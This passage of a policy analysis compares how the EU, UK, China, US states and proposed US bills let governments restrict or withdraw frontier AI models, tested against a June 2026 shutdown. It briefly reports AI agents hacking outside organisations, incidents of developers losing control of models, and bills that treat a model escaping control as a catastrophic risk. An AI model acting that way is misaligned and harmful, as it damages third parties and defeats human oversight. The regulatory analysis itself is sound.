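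The Commission needs less evidence to request a recall than to request measures that reduce a risk, at least on the wording of Article 93. It can request risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a withdrawal or recall if that is "necessary and appropriate". A developer could reply that EU law requires officials to choose the least burdensome measure that will work, so they should normally request risk-reducing measures first.

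The AI Office can also negotiate before it requests anything. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The Fable 5 shutdown also ended with commitments, but they came after the restriction.

### Notice and a hearing

Article 94 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives developers of general-purpose models the same procedural rights that makers of other products have under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Officials must give a company at least 10 working days to respond before they decide. They must then state the "exact grounds" for the decision and tell the company how to challenge it and by when.

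In an emergency, officials can act before hearing the company, but they must then hear it as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. If these rules had applied to the Fable 5 shutdown, the US government could still have acted within hours, but Lutnick would have had to explain the danger in his letter.

The Commission's procedural rules add a power to issue urgent interim orders, including orders that keep a model off the market. To issue one, the Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding (one that looks justified at first sight) that the developer broke the law, and a risk of serious damage. The rules set no time limit on these orders. A developer could argue that the Commission gave itself this power, because it wrote the rules under two clauses of the AI Act that concern evaluations and fines. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

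A developer has more rights when it faces a fine. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. An earlier draft allowed only 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The developer also receives the documents the findings mention, with confidential parts removed.

A developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read unredacted documents in the European Commission's file, as long as they don't share them with the developer. Because technical experts have access too, the lawyers avoid the difficulty that American lawyers with security clearances have with benchmark results. But the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, and the outside advisers can't see its internal papers or correspondence with national authorities.

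These rights to see the file apply to proceedings that could end in a fine. Withdrawing a model at the Commission's request might cost a developer far more than a fine would, but Article 94 doesn't mention access to the file. The developer could rely on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone access to their own file, subject to confidentiality.

### A second route, through the product

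The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It left Articles 91 to 94 unchanged but put the AI Office in charge of most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's models.

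The AI Office has powers over these products that are not in Articles 91 to 93. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates.

The rules for AI systems such as chatbots also have stronger safeguards than Articles 91 to 94, which cover the underlying models. Before finding that a company broke the rules, the AI Office must explain which measures it is considering. The company has an express right to see the file, and the AI Office must publish its decision and name the parties. Articles 91 to 94 do not require publication. The Commission could therefore tell a developer to withdraw a model without publishing its reasons, even though the AI Office would have to publish a formal finding against a chatbot built on the same model.

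### What the EU can keep secret

Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces the EU AI Act's confidentiality rule. Officials must protect trade secrets, source code, national security interests and classified information. They may ask only for data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

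The EU can therefore use secret evidence as well. The main difference from the American classified review is that in the EU, secrecy is an exception to a published procedure, which still requires officials to give the developer their grounds. No developer has yet tested how much detail "exact grounds" requires when the evidence is classified.

### Challenging the Commission in court

A developer can challenge a Commission decision at the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The General Court can annul a decision if the Commission exceeded its powers, broke an essential procedural rule or misapplied the law. It can also change the amount of a fine.

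The decision must have binding legal effects, a condition similar to the American rule on final agency action. The Commission might argue that a "request" to withdraw a model isn't binding, but that argument is weak because ignoring the request can lead to a fine.

A lawsuit doesn't suspend the decision. The developer has to request a suspension separately and show that it has a serious case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. EU judges, like American ones, seldom treat lost money as irreparable, although they may if the company might not survive. A large developer could therefore win its case long after the model had become obsolete.

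The General Court can consider security evidence that the developer hasn't seen. But in *Commission v Kadi* (2013), which concerned a Saudi businessman on a terrorism sanctions list, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether evidence supports at least one sufficient reason for the decision. If officials won't show the judges their evidence, the judges decide on what they have. US courts would apply a less demanding test to the government's decision if an American developer challenged an export control.

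Customers would find it harder to sue. Under a rule from 1963, someone who challenges a decision addressed to another person must show that it affects them in a way that sets them apart from everyone else. A company like Legion LegalTech, which lost the same service as millions of others, would probably fail that test. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, but these are mainly for reporting a developer's misconduct rather than contesting a restriction.

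### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests to reporters but did not name the companies (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

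*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Virkkunen said publicly that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

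Lawyers told reporters that the Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission can respond that another provision requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce dangers that arise from a model's development as well as its use. That argument is good for a model already on sale in the EU but weaker for an unreleased prototype.

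The Commission's strongest power is to restrict, withdraw or recall models. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could do so "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, there were no public reports that it had done any of these.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to test many models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The July amendments promise the office "adequate resources" but don't give a number. The office can draw on an independent scientific panel, whose members sign confidentiality declarations. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

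### The United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department. No statute gives it powers over developers, so it can't demand a model, order a change or block a release. Developers agree to let it test their models, often before release, and remain responsible for deciding whether to launch them. The institute has described its tests as an extra check and doesn't certify models as safe.

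It chooses what to publish. Some of its reports on hacking, such as the one on Claude Mythos Preview, are detailed, but it also shares findings privately with developers and the rest of government. Members of the public can request more information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. If officials refuse on grounds such as national security or commercial harm, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal.

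A developer has no right to a formal hearing before the institute publishes a critical report, though its agreement with the institute may let it comment first. The developer has little need to appeal, since the report doesn't restrict anything. Its strongest protection is that it can stop cooperating, which also gives the institute a reason to avoid upsetting the companies it tests. The institute's access can also depend on foreign governments, as it did during the Fable 5 shutdown.

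UK ministers could also try to use the Export Control Act 2002, which lets them restrict transfers of sensitive technology abroad, or the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets them block or unwind deals involving AI companies and some of their assets. Neither law gives them a general power to stop a domestic launch. A company could challenge a restriction in court, where the government might use secret evidence and a special advocate might represent the company's interests. The government promised in 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

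### China

China comes closest to a licensing system. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, including most chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before launch. Models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad are exempt.

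The developer tests its model or hires someone to do it, then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The provincial office passes the file to the national office. Officials can then question the model themselves.

China publishes more precise pass marks than the United States does. A technical document from February 2024 requires developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. Under that document, testers draw a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

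The listed risks are mainly about content, including threats to "socialist core values", discrimination and violations of privacy. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. Officials also have plenty of discretion despite the published numbers, because someone has to judge which answers are acceptable. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had gone to one company's office to test its model. An employee said the model failed at first for unclear reasons and passed months later, after the company asked its peers for advice.

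The regulator publishes the names of approved services and their providers, and had listed 302 services by the end of 2024. It doesn't publish test scores or a list of refusals. After approval, regulators can still order a company to correct or suspend a service.

Chinese law lets a company challenge a refusal in court or ask for an administrative reconsideration. The national regulator reconsiders its own decisions. The law on administrative licences entitles a refused applicant to written reasons, but the AI rules describe the process as a "filing", so the regulator could argue that those rights don't apply. Companies also have a reason not to challenge the regulator, because they need its goodwill for their next model. No AI developer is publicly known to have overturned a refusal in court, so the practical remedy is to change the model and apply again.

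### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

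Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers also regularly send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally before public release. Such reporting is still unusual. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents.

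New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that it covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue and gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California and New York instead rely mainly on what developers report about themselves.

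These laws give states far less power than a secret veto would. State officials don't run their own tests or approve a model before its release. In California, the attorney general has to sue to collect a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so the developer can contest the claim before a judge. A developer could honestly publish a weak framework, follow it and release a dangerous model without breaking the disclosure rules.

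California and New York both considered stronger powers. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask a court to stop a developer. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law closer to the one California enacted.

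California allows some information to stay secret. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that could harm public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the emergency services office will publish only anonymised summaries. This secrecy limits what the public can learn, but it doesn't disadvantage developers, because they wrote the reports.

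### Could Washington override the states?

A valid federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, but an executive order alone does not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to use some federal funding as leverage.

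The task force could argue that a state law burdens trade between states or conflicts with an existing federal law. Developers could also argue that these laws violate the First Amendment by compelling them to publish statements about risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate controversial content. California could answer that a description of safety tests is closer to ordinary product information than to an opinion on a controversial subject.

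None of this had displaced the three laws by early December 2026. California's law was in force, and New York had opened registration for the developers its law covers.

| | What is published? | Who tests? | Who can stop a model? | What notice does the developer get? | Who hears an appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The rules and the computing threshold; no express duty to publish withdrawal requests for models | The developer, then the AI Office or its experts if needed | The European Commission | Exact grounds and at least 10 working days to respond, except in emergencies | The General Court, then the Court of Justice on points of law |
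| United Kingdom | Results that the AI Security Institute selects | The institute, by agreement | Nobody under a dedicated AI law; ministers could try export controls | Whatever the testing agreement provides | Nobody for a test; the courts for a legal restriction |
| China | The rules, pass marks and names of approved services | The developer, then officials | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | A review before launch, sometimes without clear reasons | The regulator or the courts on paper; in practice, developers revise and reapply |
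| California, New York and Illinois | Developers' safety frameworks, with redactions | The developer, with independent audits in Illinois from 2028 | No state official has a power to approve releases | None needed for a release; California must sue before it collects a fine | The courts |

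## What would a fair process for restricting a model contain?

The EU must already give developers written reasons and time to reply. American reformers want Congress to put similar protections into US law, along with a clear power to stop a dangerous model. The two most detailed plans are from July 2026. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published one after the Fable 5 shutdown. The other is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced with bipartisan support.

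Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model in two stages. A provisional order would require only a preliminary judgement that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and hold a hearing if the developer asks for one.

### Criteria and a written finding

Public criteria let a developer know in advance what could lead to a restriction. The Atlantic Council wants them to cover at least the abilities that trigger a review, the difference between a fixable bug and a national security emergency, the notice period, and the way to appeal or narrow an order. Officials could still classify some details of the tests.

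The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to find a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping control. This definition is public, but it contains no test score, so two experts with the same benchmark results could disagree about whether a model meets it.

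A written finding records the facts and reasons so that someone else can check them. Under the bill, the Secretary must also apply any relevant test methods the department has published, and attach the results. But the section on emergency orders doesn't require the department to publish any methods, so a Secretary could avoid the technical assessment by never publishing any. Congress could close this gap and also require the finding to state the test conditions, which a developer needs to dispute a score.

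The Atlantic Council would require officials to find "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model. Read literally, that standard is too strict for a new release, because officials would have to wait for the harm to begin. The bill's test of imminent risk avoids this problem.

### Notice and a chance to reply

Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have to tell the developer about the problem and give the developer a chance to respond and fix it. Unlike the EU's rules, the bill sets no minimum period for this. If the danger left no time for notice, the Secretary could skip it but would have to deliver a written explanation of why with the order and promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

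The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the department would have to prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order. It would also have to give the developer all the information the Secretary relied on.

The hearing provision has no exception for classified evidence, although the bill allows a classified annex in reports to Congress. A Secretary who relied on an intelligence source would almost certainly refuse to disclose the details, and the Secretary and the developer would then argue about what the provision means. Congress could prevent this by requiring an unclassified summary and admitting a cleared lawyer and a cleared engineer for the developer.

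### Keeping the tester apart from the decider

An official who both runs a test and acts on the result has little reason to look for mistakes in it. The Atlantic Council therefore proposes that CAISI evaluate models and that BIS restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding. CISA would supply threat information. The Council acknowledges that CAISI would need to grow.

Another weakness is that CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, so a Secretary determined to restrict a model could pressure both. The written finding would still help, because CAISI's scientists would have to sign a conclusion that Congress or a court could later examine. Real independence would probably require protecting CAISI's director from dismissal or giving the evaluation to an agency outside the department.

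The FRONTIER Act separates the roles less. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but wouldn't need that official's agreement, and could choose the hearing officer. But the bill would require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety practices at least every six months. This would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

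### Time limits, appeals and reports to Congress

A time limit forces officials to justify a restriction again or let it end. The Atlantic Council's plan would end emergency orders after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence. The bill would let a provisional order last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order repeatedly by making a new finding on the current facts. The bill's renewal rule is more workable because officials may have no new evidence of a danger that persists.

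The developer could also ask the Secretary to lift an order early and would get an answer within 14 days. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them.

An appeal matters most when someone outside the agency hears it. Developers could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, where the judge would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The judge would decide whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, the ordinary standard of review, from which export controls are currently exempt. But except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order before a final order was issued. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a judge might never consider whether it was justified.

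Both plans would require Congress to be told quickly. The Atlantic Council wants the finding to reach the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours. The bill allows three days and sends the order to the commerce and judiciary committees, but not to the intelligence committees, which have the most experience with classified evidence. None of these committees could lift an order by itself, but their members could question the responsible officials while the restriction was in force.

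### The bills before Congress

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte proposed his bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would also override state laws that set their own requirements for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

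Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, took a different approach in S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) describes as mandatory government testing. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that didn't would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day.

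Warner's bill gives the NSA no express power to block a release once the 21 days have passed, and the agency's security advice would be voluntary. A new AI Risk Board at NIST would develop the process for deciding which abilities make a model dangerous enough for the bill to cover it. The board would include experts from outside government with Top Secret clearances, who could therefore examine secret tests. NIST would also write procedures for developers to contest the need to register a model. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026).

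Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill, also from 23 July, by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown or other limits in certain emergencies, including loss of control. A company that ignored the order could owe up to $20 million a day. CISA would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers, and much of the protection against misuse of this power would depend on those rules.

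Senators from both parties also worked on a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cited an aide and a lobbyist who said the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

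Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that include a federal role in testing AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

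### The case for stronger powers

Some groups think these bills give the government too little control. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits. They also opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

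Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators might eventually approve the largest training runs before they begin, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. After independent tests, regulators could also decide whether to authorise a model's deployment. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that its plan is acceptably safe, as regulators require for nuclear power plants. Companies that refused oversight could lose access to the most advanced chips.

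These proposals would reverse the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary must show that a model is dangerous, but Belfield's system would require the developer to show that its model is safe. The burden could determine the outcome for a model near the threshold, such as one that solves 18 of 40 tasks when the threshold is 20. Reversing it would also make a clear rulebook and a prompt appeal even more important, because a developer that got no answer could not launch.

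### Lessons from foreign investment and aviation

Two American systems already combine confidential evidence with deadlines and reasons. The first is CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments. The Director of National Intelligence writes the committee's threat analysis but has no vote. The committee has 45 days for an initial review and 45 for an investigation, plus 15 more in extraordinary cases. The president then has 15 days to decide. To block a deal, the president must find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and that most other laws are inadequate to protect it.

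When the US government reviews a foreign investment for national security risks, the companies get to see the unclassified evidence, as *Ralls v. CFIUS* requires, and can often save the deal by accepting conditions. But the statute governing these reviews bars courts from reviewing the president's findings about the threat.

Aviation law offers a better appeal. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can immediately suspend a certificate, such as an airline's authority to operate. Under section 44709 of title 49 of the US Code, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the suspension stops while the appeal continues. The board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

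The FAA also relies on manufacturers' trade secrets. When it grounded the Boeing 737 Max in March 2019 after two crashes, it published an order that cited evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking. It later invited public comment on the proposed repairs but withheld many of Boeing's technical documents, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit let the agency keep them secret. The public could read the reasons and the required repairs without seeing the designs. AI regulators would find this approach harder to copy, because aviation has detailed safety standards while AI has no agreed pass mark for dangerous abilities.

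### Would these safeguards get in the way?

Even in an emergency, most of the procedure can come after the order, as the FAA's system shows. Only a short statement of reasons has to accompany the order, and officials had time to include one in the letter they sent Anthropic. The exception for emergencies still needs a quick outside check, or officials could use it every time.

Public thresholds could help developers game the tests, though less so if the tasks stay secret. A criterion based on deaths and damage is also hard to game. The FRONTIER Act is easier to game through its coverage rule, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer could stop training just short of that number, and the Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The emergency power would then not cover a smaller, more efficient model that was very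 good at hacking.

Appeals favour companies that can afford lawyers, but they are a better way to decide who is right than private negotiation, which favours companies whose executives can phone a Cabinet secretary. Putting the burden of proof on the department reduces the cost of a hearing, and few small companies train models above the computing threshold. Customers and small firms that build on someone else's model are the most likely to lose out, because the bill gives only the frontier developer the right to a hearing.

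Developers may also share less if what they disclose can lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council therefore wants review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer. Warner's bill would reduce the problem by making access compulsory, though a developer could still keep quiet about weaknesses it had found. Aviation offers a partial solution, which is to let pilots report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days, but it can still deal with the hazard. An AI law could likewise rule out fines for weaknesses that a developer reports, while still letting the government restrict the model until the developer fixes them.

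### Fable 5 under the proposed rules

The table assumes that one of the two plans was already law in June 2026 and that Lutnick still wanted to act on June 12. It also assumes that Anthropic filed every request that day and that Fable 5 was above the computing threshold.

| Date | What happened | Atlantic Council plan | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released the models | Anthropic already knows the criteria and the notice period | Anthropic already knows the definition of catastrophic risk |
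| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive told officials about the bypass | CAISI tests the bypass | Commerce gives Anthropic notice and a chance to fix it, or records why it can't |
| 12 June | Lutnick sent his letter and Anthropic switched off both models | BIS can act only if CAISI has made a written finding | A provisional order takes effect, with its basis and the conditions for lifting it |
| 14–15 June | Anthropic's staff met officials on the 15th | Congress has the finding by the 14th | Congress has the order by the 15th |
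| 26 June | Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 | An appeal may be under way | Anthropic gets an answer to its request to lift the order |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement | The order has 12 days left | The order may still be in force |
| 12 July | The models had been back since 1 July | The order expires unless officials renew it | The hearing decision is due |

The Atlantic Council's plan would have made the biggest difference on 12 June. Under that plan, the models would have stayed online if CAISI had not finished an analysis of the risk, and the government has not published one. Even a finished analysis might not have been enough to take them offline, because nobody has publicly reported broad harm from the bypass.

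Lutnick could have acted the same day under the FRONTIER Act, but he would have had to describe the danger and state how Anthropic could end the restriction. He could also have let Fable 5 stay available if Anthropic blocked Amazon's technique, instead of barring every foreign national. Once Anthropic's new classifier met the stated conditions, he would have had to lift the order, which would have made it harder for him to seek promises about future models.

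The bill would not have settled the argument about whether rival models could do the same things. It counts help with a cyberweapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available", which supports Anthropic's argument. But a separate exclusion for public information covers only information from sources other than AI models of this kind, so the department could have argued that the abilities of GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 were irrelevant.

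Neither plan's deadlines would have guaranteed a shorter shutdown. The Atlantic Council says its 30-day limit is meant to stop an order being used indefinitely as a bargaining chip, but the actual restriction ended in less than 30 days. Under the aviation timetable, Anthropic would have had until 14 June to ask a separate board whether there was an emergency, and the board would have answered by 19 June, eleven days before Lutnick withdrew the requirement.

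The government might also have avoided the FRONTIER Act's rules. The Act would make its emergency orders the only lawful way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter relied on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The department could have called that a separate reason and kept using export controls. To prevent this, Congress would need to extend the rules to any national security order that cuts off a released model.

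If officials did have secret evidence that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, they could have shown it to Congress in a classified annex, but the public would not have seen it. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued in June, would have had no right to a hearing under the bill. Its engineers in Canada would still have had to wait for Anthropic and the government to resolve the dispute.
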